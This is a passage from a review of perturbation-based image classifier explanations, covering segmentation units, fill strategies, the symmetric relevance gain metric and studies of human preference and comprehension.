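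Search methods show how well ordinary superpixels can score when a method optimises for the test. Gu and colleagues divided each image into 64 superpixels with SLICO, a variant of SLIC. Their basic greedy search tries every remaining superpixel at each step and adds the one that raises the objective most. In the main experiments, the objective was the model's output with only the chosen superpixels visible, which is also what an insertion test measures.

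The greedy search reached an insertion area of 0.841 and a deletion area of 0.130 on images that ResNet-101 classified correctly, using about 4,080 classifier runs per image. This insertion area is slightly above Explain Any Concept's 0.834, but the classifier was different, and testing only correctly classified images probably helped.

Gu and colleagues' main proposal, TRACE, improves the start of the ranking. It samples many fixed-size sets of superpixels, keeps the sets with the highest outputs, and samples more sets like them. The greedy search then starts from the best set. On the same ResNet-101 images, insertion rose to 0.848, but deletion worsened to 0.142. A method that optimises for only one score can thus improve it while worsening the other.

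The results for their second method, CoPAIR, come closest to comparing region sizes. CoPAIR groups neighbouring superpixels into larger regions, tests these singly and in pairs, and starts the search from the best candidate. This improved the insertion area from 0.668 to 0.704 with CLIP RN101, an image classifier trained on pictures and captions, but lowered it slightly with ResNet-101, from 0.841 to 0.839.

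Gu and colleagues suggest that small regions can split evidence that works only as a whole, while large ones can include redundant background. Their main experiments all use superpixels, so they don't show whether regions that follow object outlines would do better than same-sized groups of superpixels.

### Coherent regions without a segmentation network

ShapBPT, O-Shap and MorphoSHAP are also designed to keep related pixels together, but they build their regions from the image itself or from the target model's responses.

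**ShapBPT.** Rashid and colleagues treat every pixel as a separate region at first and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{dist}(T_i, T_j) = c^2 \cdot a \cdot \sqrt{p}$$

Here *c*² is the sum over the colour channels of the merged region's squared colour range, *a* is the region's area and *p* its perimeter. Regions of similar colour merge early, and the area term keeps a few regions from absorbing all the others. The merges form the tree for the Owen values, and ShapBPT splits regions along it until it reaches a set number of classifier runs, such as 100 or 1,000.

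Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with a version that always cuts a rectangle in half along its longer side. ShapBPT generally did better across seven experiments, which covered image classification, object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. But on 574 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, the rectangle version did slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion.

LIME was a weak baseline in these experiments, at least with larger numbers of classifier runs. Rashid and colleagues gave it one segment for every five runs, so it had 200 segments at 1,000 runs, even though they had shown in earlier work that LIME's scores become more uniform with that many segments.

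ShapBPT did especially well on overlap with hand-drawn object outlines. Rashid and colleagues argue that this measure should not be biased even if a classifier relies on something other than the object, because it treats all methods alike. This does not answer Petsiuk and colleagues' objection to such measures, because methods that highlight the object still score higher. One of the seven experiments avoids this problem with an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. In that experiment, ShapBPT did better than the rectangles with the same number of runs, which shows that it finds objects efficiently when the model responds to the whole object.

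*MorphoSHAP* takes its units from the Tree of Shapes. For each brightness level, the method finds connected areas darker than that level and connected areas at least that bright, then fills any holes in them. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested, like a dark window inside a bright wall. The method drops a shape if more than half of it overlaps with shapes already selected.

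Each shape gets one of eight size levels and a label such as "circle", "rectangle" or "elongated". Users can therefore read that a large elongated structure supported the prediction, and compare such descriptions across images. The labels describe only geometry, so a wheel and a clock face both get the label "circle".

The evaluation covers five datasets and averages the results of three classifiers. It also provides independent figures for ShapBPT and for its version with rectangles. Each cell gives the insertion area, then the deletion area.

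| Dataset | Kernel SHAP, SLIC | Rectangles | ShapBPT | MorphoSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.736 / 0.223 | 0.847 / 0.280 | 0.792 / 0.175 | 0.876 / 0.126 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.776 / 0.138 | 0.843 / 0.083 | 0.811 / 0.074 | 0.876 / 0.116 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.616 / 0.364 | 0.683 / 0.384 | 0.633 / 0.330 | 0.885 / 0.116 |
| Waterbirds | 0.890 / 0.337 | 0.889 / 0.280 | 0.907 / 0.292 | 0.889 / 0.257 |
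| TissueMNIST (tissue cells) | 0.445 / 0.157 | 0.552 / 0.143 | 0.452 / 0.139 | 0.820 / 0.144 |

The rectangles beat ShapBPT on insertion on four of the five datasets. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 alone, the rectangles scored 0.869 and ShapBPT 0.802. The rectangles also scored higher in Rashid and colleagues' own experiment. Because the rectangles ignore image content and cut through objects, a high insertion score does not require units that follow visible outlines. ShapBPT did better on deletion on every dataset except Waterbirds.

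MorphoSHAP has the highest insertion area on four datasets and the lowest deletion area on three. However, the test inserts and deletes each method's own units. Some of MorphoSHAP's shapes can cover more than half of the image, so a single step can reveal most of it. On TissueMNIST, MorphoSHAP's insertion area is much higher than ShapBPT's, while their deletion areas are almost equal. A single large unit produced the same pattern in the dog example.

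MorphoSHAP also leaves pixels outside all shapes visible when it calculates the scores. If the insertion test does the same, the method's curve starts with part of the image visible. That would raise the insertion area if those pixels supported the class, but it would also make a low deletion area harder to achieve. Running every method's ranking through the same pixel-by-pixel test would remove both differences.

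**O-Shap.** Zhou and colleagues' method is the only one of the three that uses the target model's outputs to form its regions. Their results for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs with known object outlines mostly measure agreement with the object:

| Measure | O-Shap | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object | 0.338 | 0.278 (SHAP) |
| Share of the scores inside the object | 0.569 | 0.566 (SHAP) |
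| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.471 | 0.615 (SHAP) |

O-Shap clearly leads only on overlap, and on the box measure it does worse than both SHAP and h-SHAP, another hierarchical method. The paper lists a measure of how predictions change when parts of the image are altered, but the results table omits it and has no insertion or deletion scores. The evidence that O-Shap's regions work better than SLIC superpixels consists of example heatmaps, so the benefit of forming regions from the model's own outputs remains largely untested.

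None of the three papers gives a numerical comparison with SAM's segments. *MorphoSHAP* discusses Explain Any Concept as related work but leaves it out of the experiments, and Zhou and colleagues compare O-Shap only with methods that use no learned segmentation. Rashid and colleagues tried SAM's segments in LIME and found they worked better than Quickshift but took much longer, though they give no scores.

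## Controlled comparisons of region shape, number and fill

Researchers who test a new explanation method usually change the regions, their number and the scoring rule all at once. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) changed one choice at a time and included SAM segments among the region shapes.

### Confidence as random units disappear

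Their measure needs only a set of units, a fill and a target model, without any explanation. They hide the units of an image one by one in random order. After each step they record the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original image, and they average the results:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f_{\hat{c}}\big(x_{\pi,s}\big)\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of units, *π* is a random order, *x*_{π,s} is the image with the first *s* units of that order hidden, and *f*_ĉ is the probability of the original class. Blücher and colleagues call *R* the R-OMS score, short for "reference-out-of-model-scope". It is the deletion area for a random ranking. If the probability drops sharply after a few random units are hidden, *R* is low, and they consider the altered copies unreliable because the model no longer uses what is still visible.

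They compared squares, compact and flexible SLIC superpixels, and SAM segments, using a standard ResNet50 and five fills:

- the mean colour of the dataset
- content from a random training image
- a flat colour drawn from the image itself
- a simple algorithm that continues the surrounding pixels into the hole
- a diffusion model that generates plausible content for the hole

The last two are forms of inpainting, which fills a hole to match its surroundings. To keep the comparison of shapes fair, the study used images with about 75 units.

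SAM segments raised the score with all three simple fills and lowered it with both kinds of inpainting. The choice of fill therefore made less difference with SAM segments than with any other shape. The next table shows how much the score varied with each choice.

| Choice | Variation in the score |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of units | 0.074 |
| Target model | 0.055 |
| Shape of the units | 0.037 |

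Region shape mattered less than the number of regions or the fill. Blücher and colleagues concluded that SAM segments are generally not worth the computation they require for making altered copies more reliable, and that they can even do harm when combined with a diffusion fill.

This result applies to the altered copies, not to the explanations that a method builds from them. It also comes from images with many small segments. With 75 units, the average unit covers 1.3% of the image, compared with almost 5% for DSEG-LIME's average of 21. The simple fills gave higher scores with few large units, while inpainting gave higher scores with many small ones, so on this measure a simple fill would suit whole objects best.

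A high score can be misleading, however. It may mean that the fill doesn't interfere with the classifier's use of the visible units, or that the classifier is still using information from the hidden ones. A fill that left every pixel unchanged would get the highest score. Blücher and colleagues suspect that SAM's higher scores with simple fills come partly from information that leaks through the shape of the segments.

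### Flat fills that look like something else

The fill itself can seriously distort some classifiers' predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. The team also ran LIME with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-scoring regions under two different colours agreed little more than random selections would.

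Irregular regions do not solve this. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) examined 100,000 image copies in which LIME had greyed out random superpixels. The classifier gave about a fifth of them one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom.

The classifier's training matters too. Blücher and colleagues tested a second ResNet50, trained with a more elaborate procedure, and it confidently predicted the original class even when flat patches covered much of the image. Jain and colleagues got a similar improvement by retraining their ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out. But retraining produces a new classifier, and an explanation of it may not apply to the old one.

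Vision transformers can avoid the fill because they process an image as a set of square patches and can leave some out. Jain and colleagues found that their transformer's predictions stayed related to the photograph when they left patches out. A learned segment's border cuts through many patches, though, so a method would have to round the segment to whole patches. For other classifiers, the diffusion fill may be the closest substitute, because Blücher and colleagues found that in a vision transformer it had nearly the same effect on the score as leaving the patches out.

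### The outline of a hidden object

Like the dog-shaped grey patch described earlier, a flat fill over a whole object leaves an outline that a classifier may still recognise.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) gave the original account of this leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They studied tests that remove the pixels an explanation ranks highest, retrain a classifier on the altered images, and treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that those pixels mattered. The retrained classifier can learn from the shape of the hole left by the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. An accurate explanation marks the object and the test removes it, but the classifier can still infer the side from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the test scores the accurate explanation poorly.

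Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask that marks the hidden pixels, and *x*′ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side is all the information the altered image gives about the class. The first term on the right, which the test is meant to measure, is the information the visible pixels give someone who already knows the mask. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. With a flat fill, anyone can read the mask off the altered image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

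To see how large the effect can be, the team trained a network on masks alone, with no image content. The masks marked the top-ranked pixels in photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Those masks came from pixel-level explanations, not from a segmenter, and the network had trained on them. A typical target model is trained only on ordinary photographs, so it would probably recognise silhouettes far less often. The equation still identifies a specific risk for learned segments, because more accurate masks can reveal more about the class. A square tile has the same outline whatever it covers, but a good segmenter gives a cat's mask the outline of a cat.

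Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well a classifier still recognises photographs after a whole object is removed. They used a trained segmentation network to cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled each hole in four ways. The classifier, Inception-v3, recognised 92.3% of the original photographs.

| Fill for the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
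| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The 13.3% can't all be attributed to the outline, because water or branches in the background may suggest a species, and the segmentation may have missed a few feathers. Grey patches can also disrupt classification, which would lower the figure. Blurring did worst, probably because it preserves the bird's colours as well as its rough shape.

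Leakage of this kind makes an object's score too low. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.90 for the full photograph, 0.30 when a grey silhouette replaces the dog, and 0.05 when no trace of the dog remains. The grey fill then gives the dog a score of 0.60 instead of 0.85.

How much of the outline remains also depends on which other units are hidden. If one flat colour covers both the dog and the lawn around it, the border between them disappears. LIME hides about half the units in each copy of the image, so the dog's outline is usually incomplete. In Any Segment Explanation's deletion test, all the other units stay visible, so the outline is always complete.

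To make the mask hard to detect, Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour. They solve the resulting equations for all missing pixels together and add a little noise. This fill made evaluations more consistent. With a flat fill, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods (rank correlation −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The fill probably works less well for whole objects, because most pixels in such a large hole are far from any original pixel, and averaging turns them into a smooth blur.

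### Why whole objects are hard to inpaint

A generative inpainter can in principle remove the silhouette by replacing the dog with more lawn. But it fills a hole based on what surrounds it, which causes several problems when the units are objects or their parts.

Removing a segment may leave a large hole, and the surroundings may give little indication of what belongs in it. Blücher and colleagues found it hard to inpaint object-shaped patches that fit the scene, and found fewer, larger holes harder to fill than many small ones covering the same area.

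LIME also needs copies of the image that show the object without its background. Agarwal and Nguyen tested this by keeping the bird and using the inpainter DeepFill to replace everything else. DeepFill had been trained to fill gaps in a scene, not to generate the scene around an object, and it added feathers and beaks to the background.

Parts of objects cause a different problem, because an inpainter may redraw what was hidden. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid one section of a freight car, the inpainter completed the car. If the unit is a wheel, an inpainter may draw a new one. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the wheel scores close to zero even if the classifier relies on wheels. With inpainting, a unit's score reflects only the evidence that the inpainter could not reconstruct from the rest of the image. This could particularly affect DSEG-LIME's second round, where the units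 are parts.

Despite these problems, inpainting improved LIME on some measures. Agarwal and Nguyen's version, LIME-G, lowered the deletion area from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on a scene dataset. The deletion test used a flat fill, which should have favoured ordinary LIME.

### Expanding the edge of the mask

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, July 2026) repeated the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa, and found that better inpainting can make an object harder to remove. Superpixels often miss a thin rim of the object they cover, and LaMa can redraw the object from those few pixels. In one photograph, the hidden region covered three rose hips almost completely, and LaMa painted them back in.

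Their method, LILI, therefore enlarges the mask by *m* pixels on all sides. It traces the border of each superpixel and adds every pixel within a small square around each border point. In their examples, the objects remained when *m* was 0 but disappeared when it was 8, and the classifier's confidence then dropped sharply.

The team compared LILI with ordinary LIME and LIME-G on Inception-v3. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a network computes for two sets of images. The distance between altered copies and real photographs was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G. LILI's low distance confirms that LaMa's copies look realistic, but they would also look realistic if LaMa had redrawn the hidden object.

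The explanations were judged by cropping each of 100 images to the highest-scoring regions and enlarging the crop. The measure gives lower (better) values to small crops that the classifier still assigns to the right class.

| Method | Mask expansion | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | none | −1.625 |
| LIME-G | none | −1.637 |
| LIME-G | 8 pixels | −1.744 |
| LILI | none | −1.766 |
| LILI | 3 pixels | −1.816 |
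| LILI | 8 pixels | −1.692 |

LILI's best result is 0.19 below LIME's, which on this logarithmic measure corresponds to about 20% more class probability for a crop of the same size. Most of the gain came from the inpainter, and expanding the mask by 3 pixels accounted for only 0.05. That is small compared with the variation between images, since the middle half of the scores spans more than 1 for every method. The best expansion width also differed between LILI and LIME-G, so 3 pixels is not a general recommendation.

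Inpainting made the explanations less stable. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times per image and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement. LIME scored 0.89, LILI 0.85 and LIME-G 0.72. Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more stable than LIME, but they used different similarity measures and a grey fill instead of each superpixel's mean colour. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because what is painted into a hidden unit depends on which other units are hidden. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4 with LIME.

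All these experiments used superpixels. Mask expansion might suit learned segments better, because it distorts large units less. Expanding a square unit by 8 pixels on each side more than doubles its area if it is 30 pixels wide. If it is 150 pixels wide, its area grows by only 22%. But the expanded masks overlap, so hiding the dog also hides a strip of the lawn, and the dog's score includes whatever that strip contributes. Lindl and colleagues mention one method for drone images that combines SAM's masks with a diffusion model, but consider it too resource-intensive to use at scale.

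### The symmetric relevance gain

The fill also affects the tests that compare explanations. Blücher and colleagues ranked a handful of explanation methods under 40 setups, which combined four numbers of units, five fills and two versions of ResNet50. Removing the most important units first, as in the deletion test, produced 17 different rankings. Removing the least important first, which gives the insertion curve in reverse if the fill is the same, produced 23. A researcher could therefore choose a setup that favours almost any method.

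Much of the disagreement comes from the random baseline *R*. A perfect explanation can lower the deletion area from *R* to 0 at best, and can raise the other area from *R* to 1 at best. If a harsh fill makes *R* equal to 0.1, the deletion test has little room to tell good explanations from random ones. Blücher and colleagues' solution, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the difference between the two areas:

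$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least important first}} - A_{\text{most important first}}$$

A random ranking gets *R* for both areas, so its SRG is 0 with any fill. Under the same 40 setups, SRG produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

SRG can also correct for the size of units if the horizontal axis measures image area. In the earlier example of a dog that covers 30% of a photograph, the SRG is then 0.63 whether the dog is one unit or three. If the axis counts units instead, the SRG is 0.81 for one unit and 0.63 for three, so large units still have an advantage.

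The measure also allows scoring rules to be compared on identical units. With 25 superpixels and a simple inpainting fill, Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47. Hiding one unit at a time scored 0.33, and showing one at a time scored 0.25. Blücher and colleagues did not include the combination used in Any Segment Explanation, which adds the results of two such tests. Shapley values did best when the explanation and the test used the same fill, but even with the worst mismatch they scored 0.40, higher than every other method.

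### Grid squares against SLIC in 300 pipelines

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) used SRG for a much larger comparison. It broke perturbation methods into steps and recombined these into more than 300 pipelines. It tested each pipeline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with three classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). The units were either a 7-by-7 grid of squares or about 49 SLIC superpixels. The fill was always the mean colour of ImageNet, with edges that fade into the original image.

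Pihlgren and Främling also tested two ways of turning scores into a heatmap. They either gave every pixel in a unit that unit's score or smoothed the scores, so that a pixel near a border got a mixture of the scores on both sides. The table gives the average SRG in percent for four formulas. "Average when visible" is RISE's formula, and "drop when hidden" is the original output minus the average output over copies that hide the unit.

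| Formula | Grid | SLIC | Grid, smoothed | SLIC, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Drop when hidden | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| Average when visible | 15.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Without smoothing, switching from squares to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the gap between the best and worst formulas was about 1 point. This supports the paper's main claim that segmentation matters more than the formula. With smoothing, SLIC's advantage was only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about the same as the gap between formulas. Smoothing apparently offsets some of the damage from squares cutting across the image's content.

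The choice of altered copies mattered more than any of these. Averaged over the other choices, LIME's formula scored 25.8 with thousands of random copies, 24.1 with 400 and only 6.8 with 50. Fifty copies are barely enough for 49 units, because the regression must estimate as many coefficients as there are copies. Hiding one unit at a time scored 13.3 with every formula. This fits Blücher and colleagues' finding that Shapley values, which also test units in many combinations, beat single removals.

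Pihlgren and Främling did not test SAM. The soft edges they used could cause problems for object-shaped units, because the original image still shows at half strength along a straight border. Hiding a dog this way would leave a faint rim of the dog around the patch, the kind of remnant that LILI's mask expansion is designed to remove.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Blücher and colleagues found that shape mattered least, while Pihlgren and Främling put segmentation among the most important choices. These findings differ partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Blücher and colleagues ranked shape against the fill, the number of units and the target model. Pihlgren and Främling kept the fill colour and the approximate number of units fixed, and their main finding compares segmentation with the formula. The two findings could both hold if shape matters less than the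 fill but more than the formula.

They also measured different things. Blücher and colleagues hid random units, so their score measures how much the altered copies disturb the classifier. Pihlgren and Främling removed pixels in the order of an explanation's scores, with steps of equal size for both segmentations, so their results show how well the explanation separates important pixels from unimportant ones. SRG is designed to cancel out the random baseline, which is what the R-OMS score measures. For example, squares and superpixels could both have an *R* of 0.40, while the two areas were 0.49 and 0.34 for squares and 0.51 and 0.33 for superpixels. The SRG would then be 0.15 for squares and 0.18 for superpixels.

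These differences explain most of the apparent conflict. Both studies found small effects, a variation of 0.037 in the R-OMS score and a gain of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 in SRG. The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable because the studies also used different classifiers and numbers of units, and only Blücher and colleagues included SAM.

Neither result settles whether SAM segments produce better rankings than superpixels. Blücher and colleagues tested SAM only with random hiding, and the 40 setups in their SRG experiment did not vary the shape of the units. Running Pihlgren and Främling's test on SAM segments would fill this gap, but the test would need adjusting because it removes pixels in steps of about 11% of the image and breaks ties between equal scores arbitrarily. This causes few problems with 49 small units, because each step removes about five of them. But a learned segment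 that covers 40% of the image, such as a dog, would take about four steps to remove, and the result would depend partly on whether the head or the tail happened to be removed first.

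## What studies with people have measured

Deletion and insertion tests do not involve people, so they cannot show whether people learn more from an explanation that highlights a dog than from one that highlights a patch of brown fur. Several teams have run studies with human participants, but most measured which explanations participants preferred, and few measured whether participants drew correct conclusions about the classifier.

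### Four preference studies

In four studies, participants compared several explanations of the same image side by side. The team's own method won each time.

| Study | People | Images | Explanations per image | Units of the winning method | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 6 | 200 | 8 | SAM masks | 137 of 184 images with agreement |
| Knab and colleagues | 87 | 20 | 5 | SAM masks | 1,042 of 1,740 rankings |
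| Rashid and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 4 | Regions merged by colour | 41 of 80 rankings |
| *MorphoSHAP* | 43 | 150 | 4 | Nested light and dark shapes | 60.1% of trials |

Sun and colleagues tested Explain Any Concept with six graduate students in relevant fields, whom they trained for about 15 minutes. For each image, three of the six saw eight explanations in shuffled order and picked the most understandable. At least two of the three chose the same explanation for 184 of the 200 images. Random choices would have produced agreement on about 69, so the students had similar preferences. Explain Any Concept was the majority choice for 137 of those 184 images, DeepLIFT for 13 and LIME for three.

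All 600 choices came from six people, so it is hard to know whether others would choose the same way. The explanations also differed in more than their units. For a photograph of a train, Explain Any Concept showed the train, LIME showed a fragment of the image, and DeepLIFT showed hardly any visible pixels. Students who preferred the Explain Any Concept picture may have been reacting to how much of the train they could see.

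For the DSEG-LIME study, Knab and colleagues recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 28 unpaid volunteers near their research group. Participants saw each photograph with EfficientNetB4's prediction and five LIME explanations, and ranked the explanations from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective). The survey took 10 to 15 minutes, or 30 to 45 seconds per photograph.

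DSEG-LIME's explanations had an average rank of 4.16, where 5 is best, ahead of Felzenszwalb's algorithm (3.25), SLIC (3.01), Watershed (2.59) and Quickshift (1.99). On average, DSEG-LIME's explanation beat about three of its four competitors.

This is the best evidence that people prefer learned segments to superpixels, because all five explanations used the same scoring rule and a similar number of units. The published significance tests seem to treat the 1,740 rankings as independent, although each person supplied 20 of them. This overstates the certainty, but the lead is too large for the error to matter much.

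In Rashid and colleagues' ShapBPT study, 20 graduate students ranked four heatmaps by how helpful they were for understanding the model's prediction. The students knew machine learning but not explanation methods in depth. The images showed a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench.

ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10%, and the version of ShapBPT that cuts the image into rectangles in 6%. Grad-CAM computes a coarse heatmap from a network's internal activations and gradients. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangular version was statistically significant, but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) did not reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants said they liked the clear, crisp presentation, with little noise or blur. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary.

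In the MorphoSHAP study, participants from seven countries each saw 20 ImageNet photographs, each with its correct class label and four heatmaps. They chose the one or two heatmaps that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. MorphoSHAP won 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%.

People evidently also like the coherent regions that ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP build without a segmentation network. None of the four studies compared these regions with SAM's masks, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the learned segments.

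A fifth study, by Hryniewska and colleagues, looked at regions that users select by hand. After a pilot study, 20 people used LIME and LIMEcraft to assess what a model had learned and whether it was safe. They then filled in a questionnaire, in which LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question. The largest differences were in the placement of superpixel boundaries and the ability to change the number of superpixels. Assessing a model is a comprehension task, but the questionnaire measured participants' opinions of the tools, not whether they assessed the model correctly.

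### Why a clean outline wins

Knab and colleagues asked participants to rank the images that "best explain the concept", with the model's prediction given after that phrase. If the prediction is "airplane", a participant can rank the images by how cleanly they cut out the aeroplane, without thinking about how the classifier works.

Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" for any animal on snow and "husky" for any animal on grass, so it labels a husky on snow "wolf". One explanation outlines the animal and another outlines the snow. Most people would probably choose the animal if asked which better explains "wolf", although the label depends only on the background.

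A comprehension test could then show people four new photographs, with a wolf and a husky on each background, and have them predict the classifier's output. People who believe the classifier relies on the animal will be right about the wolf on snow and the husky on grass, and wrong about the other two. People who understand the role of snow will get all four right.

DSEG-LIME might well highlight the snow in this case if SAM returned it as a unit, but a preference study would then count the correct explanation as a failure. None of the four studies included a control that outlined the main object without using the classifier, so it is unknown how close such an outline would come to the winners' popularity.

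Preferences also differed from other measures within the same projects. Rashid and colleagues' participants put the rectangles last in 38 of 80 rankings, although the rectangles had scored slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion with the same classifier. In Knab and colleagues' removal and preservation tests, Watershed did better than the other superpixel algorithms, but people ranked it fourth out of five. These disagreements show that a preference cannot replace a fidelity test, but they do not prove that people chose badly, because deletion and insertion scores have their own faults.

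### Recognising objects and concepts

Two studies set tasks with right answers, but the answers did not depend on what the classifier would do.

Before stating their preferences, participants in *MorphoSHAP* saw a heatmap and a copy of the image with everything outside the highlighted region masked. To identify the object, they chose one of four classes or "Not sure". Every method revealed the same number of pixels for a given image. Participants were right in 91.7% of trials with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with rectangles.

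The paper calls this task "forward simulation", which usually means predicting a model's output, but here the right answer was the image's own class. The task therefore measures how recognisable the visible region is. An explanation that correctly highlighted the water behind a bird would do badly, because people can't identify a bird from the water.

Participants preferred MorphoSHAP about four times as often as Grad-CAM, even though they performed about equally well with both. The gap of two percentage points in performance could easily be due to chance with this number of trials. The paper reports the shortest median decision time for MorphoSHAP, 6.78 seconds, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

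In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing learned segments with superpixels. Their method describes a class through named concepts, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A language model proposes the names, and GroundedSAM, a segmenter that accepts text prompts, finds the matching regions. They compared it with methods including ACE, which forms concepts by grouping similar superpixels from many images.

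Fifty-eight participants saw an image with one concept highlighted, then had to find the same concept among five candidates from the same class, each illustrated with example images. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. Participants correctly matched 72.1% of ConEx's concepts, compared with 58.5% of ACE's and 34.3% of those from a third method, MCD.

The lead over ACE suggests that people find it easier to recognise the same concept in different images when the regions are learned segments whose content people can name. But the methods also differ in how they select and represent concepts, so the segments may not account for the whole gap. People can also match one beak with other beaks without knowing whether the classifier uses beaks.

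Raising the score on this task could even reduce people's understanding of the classifier. Elisha and colleagues select concepts partly by how well they cover the object that defines the class. They suggest that concepts which make sense to people may reduce the influence of background artefacts and dataset biases on explanations. But if the classifier relies on the background, an explanation that omits the background will not show this fault, which is the one a user most needs to find.

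### Predicting the classifier's output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested comprehension directly with 1,150 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They assumed that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output on new images.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation of each prediction. They then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without explanations. Hiding the explanations matters because they can give away the answer. Learned segments would often do this, since a viewer who sees a neat outline of a dog can guess that the classifier said "dog".

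Colin and colleagues measured the benefit of an explanation method after *K* training images as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output on a new image *x*. The numerator is the accuracy of people who trained with explanations, and the denominator is the accuracy of people who saw the same images and predictions without them. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The overall utility combines the results after 5, 10 and 15 images.

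The team chose three tasks, each with a different practical purpose:

- **Spotting a bias.** The classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Half the images shown were ones it got wrong, so knowing the animals did not help.
- **Learning an unfamiliar strategy.** The classifier separated two plant families by their leaves, which non-experts find hard.
- **Understanding errors.** A ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half the images shown were misclassified.

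About 30 people took part in each condition. One control group saw heatmaps of what stands out visually in the image, calculated without the classifier. The table gives the overall utility, with an asterisk where a method was significantly better than no explanation.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34\* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
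| Occlusion | 1.22\* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20\* | 1.13\* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11\* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13\* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

With Grad-CAM, people predicted the husky classifier's output correctly 84% of the time in the last round, compared with 63% without explanations. None of the explanations improved people's predictions on the foxes.

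Occlusion is a perturbation method that hides one square patch at a time. Its success with the huskies shows that people can discover a background bias without units that follow object outlines. Grad-CAM did best on the same task even though its heatmaps are blurry, so the crispness that Rashid and colleagues' participants had liked was evidently not what mattered most for finding the snow.

One result gives some support to large, simple units. Colin and colleagues estimated each heatmap's complexity by how much a standard image format could compress it. Simpler heatmaps tended to be more useful in the husky task, but the pattern was unclear for the leaves. An explanation made of one or two whole objects is simple, so it might help in similar cases if it highlights the evidence the classifier uses.

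Better outlines may not fix the failure on the foxes. Heatmaps were least useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two classes. Colin and colleagues suggest that such explanations show where the classifier finds its evidence but not what that evidence is. If a classifier distinguishes two animals by their ears, people also need to know whether it responds to pointed or rounded ears. A learned segment that covers exactly the ear, even one named "ear", does not show which shape the classifier responds to.

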